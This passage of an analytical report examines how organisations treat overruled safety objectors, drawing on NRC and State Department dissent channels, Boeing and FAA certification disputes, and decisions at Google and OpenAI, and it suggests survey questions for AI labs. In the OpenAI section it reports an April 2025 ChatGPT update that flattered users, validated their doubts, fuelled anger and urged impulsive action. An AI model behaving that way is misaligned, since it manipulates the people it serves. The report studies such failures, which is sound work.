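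Other changes aim to settle disputes faster. A review in November 2018 made 20 recommendations, including letting the deciding official use a smaller panel or none. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that the agency planned to adopt all 20. The 2020 and 2023 rules added rapid resolution, and the 2023 rules also let deputies decide cases. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (October 2025) called for quicker decisions and "off-ramps" that resolve disagreements without escalation.

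Like NASA's efforts to settle disagreements before anyone files, rapid resolution could help an objector or pressure her to withdraw. In a 2018 survey, most people who had used the procedures cared more about whether they worked than about their speed. Rapid resolution also makes the number of completed cases harder to interpret, because the agency closes a case when the objector withdraws it. If that number falls, staff may be raising fewer objections, or managers may be settling more of them early.

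The 2020 rules also define a chilling effect more narrowly than Pedersen's study did, because the perception that managers suppress or punish concerns must be "reasonable". This wording protects managers from blame for unfounded fears, but the change may matter because an engineer who keeps quiet out of unfounded fear still withholds what he knows.

In August 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed references to its union agreement from its *NRC Management Directives System* (2025), citing an executive order on federal labour relations. The 2020 non-concurrence rules had listed that agreement's grievance procedure as one of seven places where an employee could take a complaint of reprisal. Staff whom the union represented may have lost this option, although they can still go to the inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which is outside the agency.

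### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department gives dissenting staff much less of a review. It created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send foreign policy objections directly to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff. According to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, objectors generally receive a reply within 60 days, but it often just restates existing policy, and they cannot appeal. Except for a surge in the late 1970s, staff have used the channel about five to ten times a year, and the department publishes no data on its use. The department forbids retaliation, but its inspector general confirmed that Jean Kennedy Smith, then ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates who used the channel in 1994. She received a reprimand and kept her job. Joseph Cassidy, a former diplomat who had used the channel himself,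 advised a colleague not to use it unless this was "the issue of her career". Staff who see the channel that way won't use it for the early, uncertain worries that might be easiest to fix. Still, more than 1,000 employees signed a single dissent in 2017 against President Trump's travel ban.

### Survey questions an AI lab could reuse

An AI lab could adapt several of the NRC's questions and use the agency's results as a rough comparison. Pedersen recommended adding the last question in the table.

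| Question for lab staff | What it helps measure | NRC staff in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe to speak up here most of the time? | Psychological safety | 77% yes |
| In the past year, have you heard of a colleague meeting a negative reaction after raising a safety objection? | What people learn from others' experience | 20% yes |
| Would you use the formal dissent procedure if you had reason to? If not, why not? | Willingness to escalate, and what prevents it | 62% yes, 15% no |
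| Does the lab give credit to people who raise concerns? | Whether speaking up brings any reward | 58% yes |
| Have you suffered reprisal for raising a concern? If so, did you report it? | Reprisal that official complaints miss | No such question |

The lab should also ask people who are unsure about the dissent procedure why they are unsure. The NRC's list of possible reasons included fear of consequences and a belief that managers would not consider the concern fairly, which is close to a belief that objecting is futile. Respondents could choose several reasons, so a lab that wants to know which matters most should ask for the main one.

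None of the questions in Pedersen's study is directly about staying silent. A lab could ask, "In the past year, did you notice a possible safety problem and decide not to raise it?" It could then give those who answer yes a list of reasons to choose from, such as doubt about the evidence, fear of a penalty or the belief that nothing would change. This would still miss people who have come to see a danger as normal. The lab could also ask whether respondents know of an objection that managers overruled, and whether anyone explained the decision. Comparing the answers could show whether people who know of an unexplained decision hold back more than those who know of an explained one, though the two groups might differ in other ways.

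A survey every three years can't isolate the effect of one launch decision. A lab could ask the same few questions every quarter and compare the teams that saw an override with those that did not. It would need to be careful with small numbers, because if 200 people answer each time, a fall from 77% to 70% in the share who feel safe is only 14 people and could easily be chance.

Small teams also make it hard to promise anonymity. In a group of eight evaluators, a manager could probably guess who said they kept quiet about the last release, and the evaluators know this when they answer. An outside body could collect the responses and give the lab only combined results, with no figures for very small teams.

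## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration: overruled specialists and rising report counts

Like the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has surveyed its safety staff about speaking up. Dated records also describe managers at the FAA and Boeing overruling specialists, and some cover enough time to show what the specialists did next. After a panel blew off a Boeing airliner in January 2024, reports of problems to the company and the FAA multiplied within weeks.

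### Boeing employees who check Boeing aircraft

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it has too few engineers to check everything. The law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Committee's Democratic staff wrote after two crashes, describes the arrangement at Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, judged on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met FAA rules. Boeing paid these representatives and its managers supervised them, while an FAA office of 42 to 45 people oversaw their work.

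A lab that judges its own model is in a similar position, because its evaluators work for the company whose product they might delay. Boeing's representatives have one advantage in that they act for a government agency that can refuse a certificate, while the evaluator in the hypothetical launch meeting acts only for her employer.

In practice, the FAA often didn't learn what the representatives knew. Under an earlier system, individual designees dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The current system, introduced in 2005, put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching FAA specialists.

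The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger it wrongly, and in 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the second concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Neither concern reached the FAA, and no rule required the representatives to pass them on. MCAS played a central part in the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people on board.

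Nobody has shown that fear stopped the representatives from going to the FAA. They may have felt, as Boisjoly and Rocha did, that an engineer's duty ends once colleagues have considered the objection.

### A proposal rejected on cost

Some Boeing engineers wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, which calculates an aircraft's speed from other data, such as satellite positioning, when the usual instruments fail. Boeing's 787 already had it. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document recommended it for the 737 as one of eight changes to reduce loss-of-control accidents.

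In an internal complaint that newspapers reported in October 2019, an engineer alleged that staff had proposed the new system three times and that managers had rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots who flew the previous 737 would not need simulator sessions for the MAX, and adding the new system might have required them. In 2020 an engineer who had advocated the system told a Senate committee that a manager had argued against it in 2015 by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

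It is uncertain whether the system would have prevented either crash. It might have given the first crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but the second crew diagnosed the problem correctly and still crashed.

The three attempts suggest that some people who wanted the system kept asking for it after the first refusal. The complaint described a high fear of retaliation "despite all official assurances", but the engineer still filed it. By then two aircraft had crashed, and an engineer who had expected nothing from another internal memo might reasonably have expected more from a complaint.

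### Specialists whom the FAA overruled

FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists on the cables that control the 737 MAX's rudder. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through nearby controls, and FAA rules require manufacturers to minimise that danger. In 1997 the agency had warned Boeing that new engines on a later 737 would require another review of the cables. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design.

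At least six specialists refused to endorse the offer. Their refusal triggered a safety review, and in January 2017 a panel of four engineers and two managers found that the approach did not meet the minimum level of safety. An oversight board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the deciding official had considered the recommendations and that the agency had followed all its rules and procedures. The FAA certified the MAX that March. By the House Committee's count, at least 18 FAA officials had recommended otherwise, including 13 technical experts.

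The Committee accepted that managers may overrule experts but objected that nobody had given these experts a substantive rebuttal. The reply addressed procedure but not the engineering, so the experts did not learn what evidence might have changed the decision. NASA's dissent rules would not have allowed such a reply, because they require an official who rejects a dissent to explain why.

In a dispute over the 787, the record shows more of what happened afterwards. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing so that lightning would not ignite the fuel inside. It decided in 2018 that the foil was unnecessary, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before seeking FAA approval. The events of 2019 ran as follows:

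| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 February | The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejects the change |
| 1 March | After Boeing appeals, FAA managers reverse the rejection |
| 2 April | An FAA memorandum records a formal difference of professional opinion |
| 14 June | An FAA expert writes to seven colleagues that Boeing is "rushing the certification" |
| 27 June | An FAA employee files a memo refusing to endorse handing a related safety assessment to Boeing |
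| 29 August | An FAA whistleblower talks to the House Committee's staff |
| November | The Committee raises the matter with the FAA |

The reversal did not silence everyone, since people were still objecting in writing nearly four months later. Their objections then went outside the agency, as in many of the whistleblower cases that Beri and Baker studied. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, told Committee staff that he knew nothing of the dispute until the Committee raised it. If so, he learned of it through a report to Congress rather than through the internal memos.

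These records overrepresent people who persisted, because a specialist who gave up on 2 March left no memo for the Committee to find. The timeline therefore can't show how many gave up.

### An objector who left and then spoke louder

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 about exhausted workers and schedule pressure. He recommended pausing the production line. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said the military would stop in such conditions. By his account, the programme head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". The line kept speeding up, and Pierson retired early that August.

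After the first crash, in October, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, and he later took his concerns to its general counsel, its board and the FAA. In December 2019 he testified to Congress. Hirschman worried that exit deprives an organisation of its most useful critics. Pierson did leave Boeing's factory, but leaving freed him to complain more widely. The House Committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash, so his case is evidence about how a rejected objector behaves, not about whether he was right.

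### What the two staff surveys found

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in November 2016, while the MAX was going through certification. More than 520 took part, about a third of them if Boeing already had 1,500 at the time. Of those who answered, 39% had felt what they took to be undue pressure, four in five of them more than once. In the same survey, 29% worried about consequences if they reported such pressure.

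When a congressman asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive replied that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. But more than a quarter were worried about reporting it, so more training on the procedure would have done little to help them.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020. It invited all 7,147 of them, and 1,814 (25%) replied. It also held 25 focus groups.

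| View in the FAA survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| My front-line manager supports safety | 71% |
| I am comfortable reporting safety concerns | 69% |
| Concerns go unreported because nobody will address them | 49% |
| Fear of retribution is one reason employees don't report | 34% |

More respondents pointed to futility than to fear, whereas at the NRC, most of the staff who were unwilling to use the dissent procedures gave fear as a reason. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the contrast may not mean much, but it fits what happened at the FAA, where managers overruled specialists without giving them an engineering answer. One respondent complained that managers neither acknowledged experts' recommendations nor explained why they had decided differently. Another, quoted by Reuters reporter David Shepardson, summed up the message to staff as "Don't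 rock the boat with Boeing."

It is unclear whether the 49% were describing themselves or their colleagues. Since 69% were comfortable reporting, many were probably describing colleagues. The survey also came after two crashes and months of hostile press coverage, which could have lowered opinions of leaders even among respondents who had never heard of the rudder cables.

### The expert panel of 2024

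Congress responded to the crashes with a law that ordered an outside panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its use of delegated authority. The panel published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel found a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and its workers. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked Boeing's aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation.

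Boeing had by then reorganised how it managed its representatives to protect them better. The panel considered this an improvement, but according to the summary by Patient Safety Learning (2024), it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salary decisions and the rankings that determine whom Boeing lays off first. Both can hurt an employee without anyone mentioning the objection.

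A dispute from that spring shows how hard such cases are to settle. SPEEA (2024), the union for Boeing's engineers, said that two representatives had held to their position under heavy pressure and then received damaging performance reviews. The union's spokesman left open whether this was "capital R 'Retaliation'". Boeing refused to give the union its report to the FAA on the matter.

The panel also found that Boeing kept changing its safety training and procedures, which confused employees. This confusion could reduce reporting even among employees who aren't afraid to report and don't think it futile, because someone who isn't sure which procedure applies, or where to take a concern, may put off raising it.

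In Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, a Boeing manager said that raising a concern generally led to some improvement, but admitted that the company had not done enough to tell other representatives about it. Those representatives could therefore have kept believing that speaking up was futile even when it wasn't.

The panel did not examine individual disputes. One of its members told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress had not asked the panel to investigate specific incidents. The panel's findings describe a climate and can't show that any particular override caused it.

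### Reports before and after the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The aircraft landed safely. Boeing urged its staff to use Speak Up, a confidential reporting channel that it had set up in 2019. The published counts cover different periods:

| Reports | Period in 2024 | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
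| Speak Up | January–February | January–February 2023 | Up more than 500% |
| Speak Up | January–February | All of 2023 | About equal |
| Speak Up | January–March | January–March 2023 | Up more than 500% |
| Whistleblower reports to the FAA about Boeing | 5 January–May (126) | All of 2023 (11) | More than 11 times as many |

The first figure comes from a Boeing safety report (2024), and the second from Lisa Fahl, a Boeing vice president quoted by SupplyChainBrain (2024). Fox Business reported the quarterly figure in *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* (2024). The FAA gave Bloomberg its own count for *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024).

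A rise of 500% means six times as many reports. This agrees with Fahl's figure, because two months are a sixth of a year, and it suggests that early 2023 was not unusually quiet. The FAA's figures understate the increase in the rate of reporting because they compare about five months with twelve. The FAA received about 28 times as many whistleblower reports per day in those months as in 2023, although 11 reports is a small baseline.

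A rise in reports can mean more problems or more willingness to report them. More problems are the least likely explanation for most of this rise, because Boeing's factories could hardly have started producing six times as many defects within eight weeks. The FAA did have 16 enforcement cases pending against Boeing in August 2024, half of them opened since the accident, according to Fortune (2024). But the FAA was also scrutinizing Boeing much more closely, and some of the cases may have begun with the new reports.

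If staff noticed as many problems before the accident as after it, they had been reporting at most one in six through Speak Up, since even now they can't be reporting more than all of them. This would be alarming if the rest went unmentioned, but much less so if staff had been telling their supervisors and Boeing's campaign moved those conversations into Speak Up, or if several people were now reporting the same fault.

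Greater trust in Boeing probably explains some of the rise, but the evidence for this is weak. The expert panel's report, published in the middle of the surge, described employees who doubted they could speak up safely. The panel did its research earlier, so trust could have improved since, but eight weeks is a short time for that. Whistleblower reports to the FAA also grew proportionally faster than reports to Speak Up, Boeing's internal channel. If the rise came mainly from greater trust in Boeing, one would expect the reverse.

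Increased attention is the explanation that best fits the rise in reports. A company spokesperson credited increased promotion of Speak Up, and Fahl said that reports had "exploded" because "we're continually encouraging it". The accident probably contributed as much as the promotion. Regulators, journalists and Congress were all watching Boeing, so a mechanic who had given up on a complaint had reason to think someone would now act on it, even if he feared a penalty as much as before.

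Boeing presumably has the information to tell these explanations apart. If many of the reports described problems that staff had first noticed before January 2024, those reports were a backlog from when staff kept quiet. The share of reports that investigators confirmed would also help. If Boeing confirmed 40 of every 100 reports both before and after the accident, the extra reports were as valuable as the old ones. If it confirmed only seven of every 100 afterwards, the campaign mostly added reports that investigators did not confirm.

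### The record in 2025 and 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board finished its investigation of the door-plug accident in 2025. Factory workers had opened the plug for a repair, and no one put back the bolts that secured it. The Board blamed Boeing for giving workers too little training, guidance and oversight to follow the company's process for recording removed parts. It did not attribute the accident to an overruled objection. The surge in reports is therefore evidence of how staff respond to an accident and a publicity campaign, and only indirect evidence of how they recover after being overruled.

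In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Trust did not recover quickly. In a survey reported by Airways, 67% of Boeing's employees were proud to work there, but only 42% had confidence in senior leaders. Employees also said it was difficult to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

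Boeing repeated its culture survey in November 2025. According to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026), answers to every original question were more positive than nine months earlier. Trust may therefore have been growing by then, but the surge in reports came nearly two years earlier, so that growth can't explain it. The report counts end in May 2024, so they don't show whether staff kept reporting once the attention faded.

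## Three decisions taken over staff warnings at Google and OpenAI

The disputes at Boeing and the FAA left dated memos, panel findings and staff surveys. Outsiders know much less about how AI labs handle objections, but public records of three decisions show roughly who objected and why the company overruled them. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 2023 although reviewers thought it wasn't ready. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 although some testers found its behaviour slightly off. That June, OpenAI decided not to tell police about a user who went on to kill eight people.

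### Google's Bard, 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no consumer product like it. Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December and set out to catch up. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, reports that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group in December. The group checks products against Google's AI principles. Google scores products on several measures before release. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

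In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. One employee found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In March, members of Gennai's own team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Bloomberg's sources, Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an "experiment".

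Gennai replied that the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who then approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. If her account is right, the reviewers were overruled on the launch but may have secured some limits on it.

An unnamed former employee gave a harsher version in Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, alleging that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before sending the product to the leadership. In both versions she changed what the reviewers had written. The leaders knew what they were overruling if she only added risks, but they may never have heard the real objection if she softened the reviewers' conclusion, just as the senior shuttle officials never heard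 Thiokol's. NASA's dissent procedure reduces this danger by having both sides present the case together.

Thousands of people could see the override, but most of them probably saw little of how it was decided. Someone who had read the February note would have seen a blunt plea and then a launch. Far fewer people probably knew about the team's risk evaluation until Bloomberg wrote about it in April, and Gennai gave her explanation to a news organisation after the launch. Most onlookers may therefore have seen an unexplained dismissal, even if the leaders had considered the risks carefully.

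Google did not concede a mistake. A spokesman told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in its responsible AI teams. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary, except in areas such as biometrics and children. Google had also curtailed some of the mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice doubts, citing guidelines against toxicity. Several employees considered this a way of policing speech. It is unclear whether these restrictions came before or after the note about Bard, so they may not have been a response to it.

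The evidence on later reporting comes from the same interviews. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, now that releasing AI products came before everything else. Staff responsible for the safety of new products said they had been told not to get in the way. These statements are direct evidence that, within weeks of the launch, staff believed speaking up had little impact, but Bard was only one possible cause. Google had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team two years earlier, and a former employee said that managers' discouragement of fairness work had affected the employee's own performance review. Staff could have come to fear speaking up, and to think it futile, well before anyone tested Bard.

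Unhappy people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Nobody counted the concerns that ethics staff kept to themselves after March 2023. The staff who said speaking up inside Google was futile were still willing to speak to a journalist, which fits the shift towards reporting to outsiders that Beri and Baker found among whistleblowers.

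### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

The second decision is unusually well documented because OpenAI itself described it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to please the user, for example by flattering them or agreeing with things it should question. ChatGPT ran on the GPT-4o model at the time.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour, and separate safety tests. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, in an A/B test. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model to see how it behaved. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks".

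Some of these expert testers indicated that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI doesn't report that any tester asked for a delay. The warning was therefore much weaker than the one about Bard and barely counts as a safety objection.

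OpenAI's account does not name the person who decided to launch the update. OpenAI said the update had done well in testing and the company had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it. The update reached all users by Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

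The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because one change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures. OpenAI concedes only that the A/B tests lacked the right signals, but its description implies that the testers were one of the few checks that did not depend on what users liked. Willison, a software developer, wrote in a blog post (2025) that the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

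Still, a vague sense of unease is hard to weigh. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem. Testers feel that something is off with 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones, while A/B results look good for 70% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. When the testers are uneasy and the A/B results look good, the chance of a serious problem is

(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 21%.

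With these invented numbers, the testers' unease is a good reason to spend a few more days investigating. But an executive who always launched anyway would be right roughly four times out of five. The testers would see the company overrule them repeatedly without visible harm, and might come to distrust their own impressions.

On 2 May, eight days after the rollout began, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers' impressions had hinted at something important. It promised these changes:

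| | Before the update | Promised on 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems such as deception and hallucination (making things up) | Tests mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a launch | Can formally block a launch, as can problems of reliability or personality |
| Testers' impressions | An informal check, which good results elsewhere could outweigh | Count for more in the final decision, and can block a launch even if A/B results look good |
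| Sycophancy | No specific test in the release process | A specific test in the release process |
| Early testing by users who opt in | No such phase | An extra phase before some launches |

The second row matters most for later reporting, because testers can learn from it that OpenAI can act on a concern they can't yet quantify. But OpenAI did not give testers a veto, specify how many uneasy testers would stop a launch, or promise to answer testers whose warnings it rejects. Testers can't find out how much their impressions now count until they next disagree with the metrics.

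A sycophancy test should also help, since a tester could then back up a feeling with a score. But *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, a blog post written after the withdrawal, questions what such tests would have shown even if OpenAI had run them.

It is unclear how many colleagues knew about the testers' doubts before the launch, but after 2 May anyone could read about them and the company's admission. Most overruled objectors are never vindicated so quickly and publicly, and the experience probably strengthened the testers' belief that speaking up can change something. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published how many warnings testers raised before later launches or how many of those launches it delayed.

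*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a press investigation reposted by the MIT Media Lab, describes a study of heavy ChatGPT users that OpenAI and an MIT lab published in March 2025. OpenAI's safety researchers said the study gave them the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until after reports of severe effects on some users.

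It is unclear whether the researchers hesitated before or after the April update, so this episode can't show what effect the override or the admission had. A simple count of concerns would miss this kind of reticence, because the researchers had spoken up, or at least others knew about their idea, but they were unsure how far to press it.

Some problems were never raised as concerns. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the same investigation, OpenAI's investigations team was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even a team that reported everything it noticed would therefore have reported little about self-harm or distress.

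### The Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some saw signs of real violence. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. After the ban, she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the attack.

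OpenAI said in February that it had not called the police because the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). The plaintiffs suing the company allege that its investigators had found a credible threat against real people. Both could be true, because a threat can be credible without being imminent, and the attack came eight months later. Under such a rule, an employee who is convinced that a danger is real but can't say when it will happen will lose the argument.

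Reports differ on who made the decision, even when they rely on the same Wall Street Journal story. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that the dozen employees themselves decided not to alert the authorities. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that leaders overruled the employees who had recommended a report to the police.

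Only the last two versions clearly describe an override. The difference would also matter to the people who had wanted to call the police. Employees who lose an argument among peers may start to doubt their own judgment, while those overruled by executives are more likely to doubt that the executives will listen.

Court filings give a more specific and more disputed account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that people present at the shooting filed on 2 September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team urged the company to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled it. One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone under him, and alleges that chief executive Sam Altman ratified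 it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something plaintiffs believe but do not know first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. In a 6 December motion, OpenAI also denied that Altman was involved and that the company had been protecting its image or valuation.

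EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reported on an amended complaint, filed two days after that motion, which alleges that OpenAI rejected the investigators' recommendation twice. The investigators may have asked again after a first refusal, which would be the only sign in these three cases of what objectors did next. Alternatively, two people may have rejected a single request in turn. The court has not ruled on OpenAI's liability, and a hearing on the motion is due on 11 February 2027.

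At first, perhaps only the dozen or so people in the debate knew about the disagreement. Most of their colleagues probably learned of it from the press in February 2026, after the attack, and so heard about the warning and the deaths at the same time. That makes the objectors look more clearly right than they could have in June. Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

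On 3 December a federal judge ruled that most of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT could become public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), so colleagues may soon be able to judge more for themselves. Only the conversations from before the ban are relevant to what the reviewers could have known.

### New referral rules and a count of referrals

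OpenAI told Canadian officials in a letter on 26 February 2026 that it had made its criteria for alerting the police more flexible, according to EconoTimes. It also planned to contact Canadian authorities directly and improve how it detects banned users who return. In April, Altman wrote to the community of Tumbler Ridge to apologise for not alerting the police. Fortune quotes him as writing that an apology was needed "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss".

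Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the rules changed. In April, a company post gave the standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", much as before. In September, British Columbia also sued, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported the claim that OpenAI had not delivered the reforms it promised.

OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement seem to have risen a lot. On 30 October, the company announced that it had made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company typically made 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many.

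That comparison is rough. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not break the figure down, so the two counts may not cover the same kinds of referral. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Better detection or more users could also have raised the number, but the increase is so large that looser criteria probably explain part of it.

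Inshorts also describes a meeting at which staff pushed for more frequent reports to the police while the legal team argued for users' privacy. If the count is a fair guide, those staff have since got much of what they wanted. They may now believe more strongly that objecting works, or they may believe that the change required a massacre and dozens of lawsuits.

The company's defence in court could complicate that lesson. In its December motion, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that it is not like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). An employee who reads both the apology and the motion may wonder whether managers now think the objectors were right, although a company can regret a decision and, without contradiction, deny that the law required a different one.

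The lawsuits could also affect what people put in writing. Investigators who have seen lawyers argue over an internal recommendation may word the next one more cautiously or make sure there is a clear record, though nobody has published evidence of either.

### How a warning about a user differs from one about a model

Unlike an evaluator who asks for two more weeks before a launch, the Tumbler Ridge objectors wanted the company to act rather than wait. They were not holding up a product that customers expected, so the company did not face the usual pressure to meet a launch date. The case against their request was also stronger than the case against a delay, because most people who describe violence to a chatbot never attack anyone, and an unnecessary report can send the police to an innocent person's door. An unnecessary delay to a model mainly loses the company time and money.

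Investigators also make such recommendations much more often than a lab releases a major model. They can learn fairly quickly how often managers agree with them, while an evaluator might have only two or three launches a year to judge from. Perceived impact could therefore fall or recover faster among investigators.

Of the features of these cases, the burden of proof applies best to model releases. Under OpenAI's threshold, staff had to show that a danger was credible and imminent before the company would act. Columbia's engineers similarly had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures of the wing. A safety framework can impose the same burden if a lab releases a model unless someone proves that it has crossed a risk threshold. The evaluator in the invented launch meeting has two higher scores and a list of tests she has not repeated, which are reason to worry but not proof.

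In both settings, the workload of the people who look for problems can affect how many they report. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. If a team that small reports few problems, its members may not have had time to find more.

### After an admission

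Google defended its decision on Bard, while OpenAI admitted fault in both of its cases, about a week after the GPT-4o launch began and about ten months after the debate about the Tumbler Ridge account. Reports on all three decisions mostly describe warnings that failed to change the outcome, with much less about penalties for giving them. If Sherf and colleagues are right that how much people speak up depends mostly on how much impact they think they have, the overrides would have led staff to offer fewer warnings, and the admissions might have reversed some of that.

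In the earlier hypothetical calculation, an onlooker who watched one override lowered his estimate of the chance that objecting works from 1/2 to 1/3. If the company later admits its mistake and changes the rule, he might count that override as a success instead, which would raise his estimate to 2/3. He would then be more willing to object than he was at the start.

He might reasonably refuse to recount it, though. Both of OpenAI's admissions came after the public had seen the harm, so they are weak evidence that the company will listen to the next warning in time to prevent harm. A changed rule is better evidence because it applies before anyone knows the outcome. But it can persuade staff only if they see it stop or delay something, and very few of them might know about a launch that OpenAI quietly postponed because testers felt uneasy.

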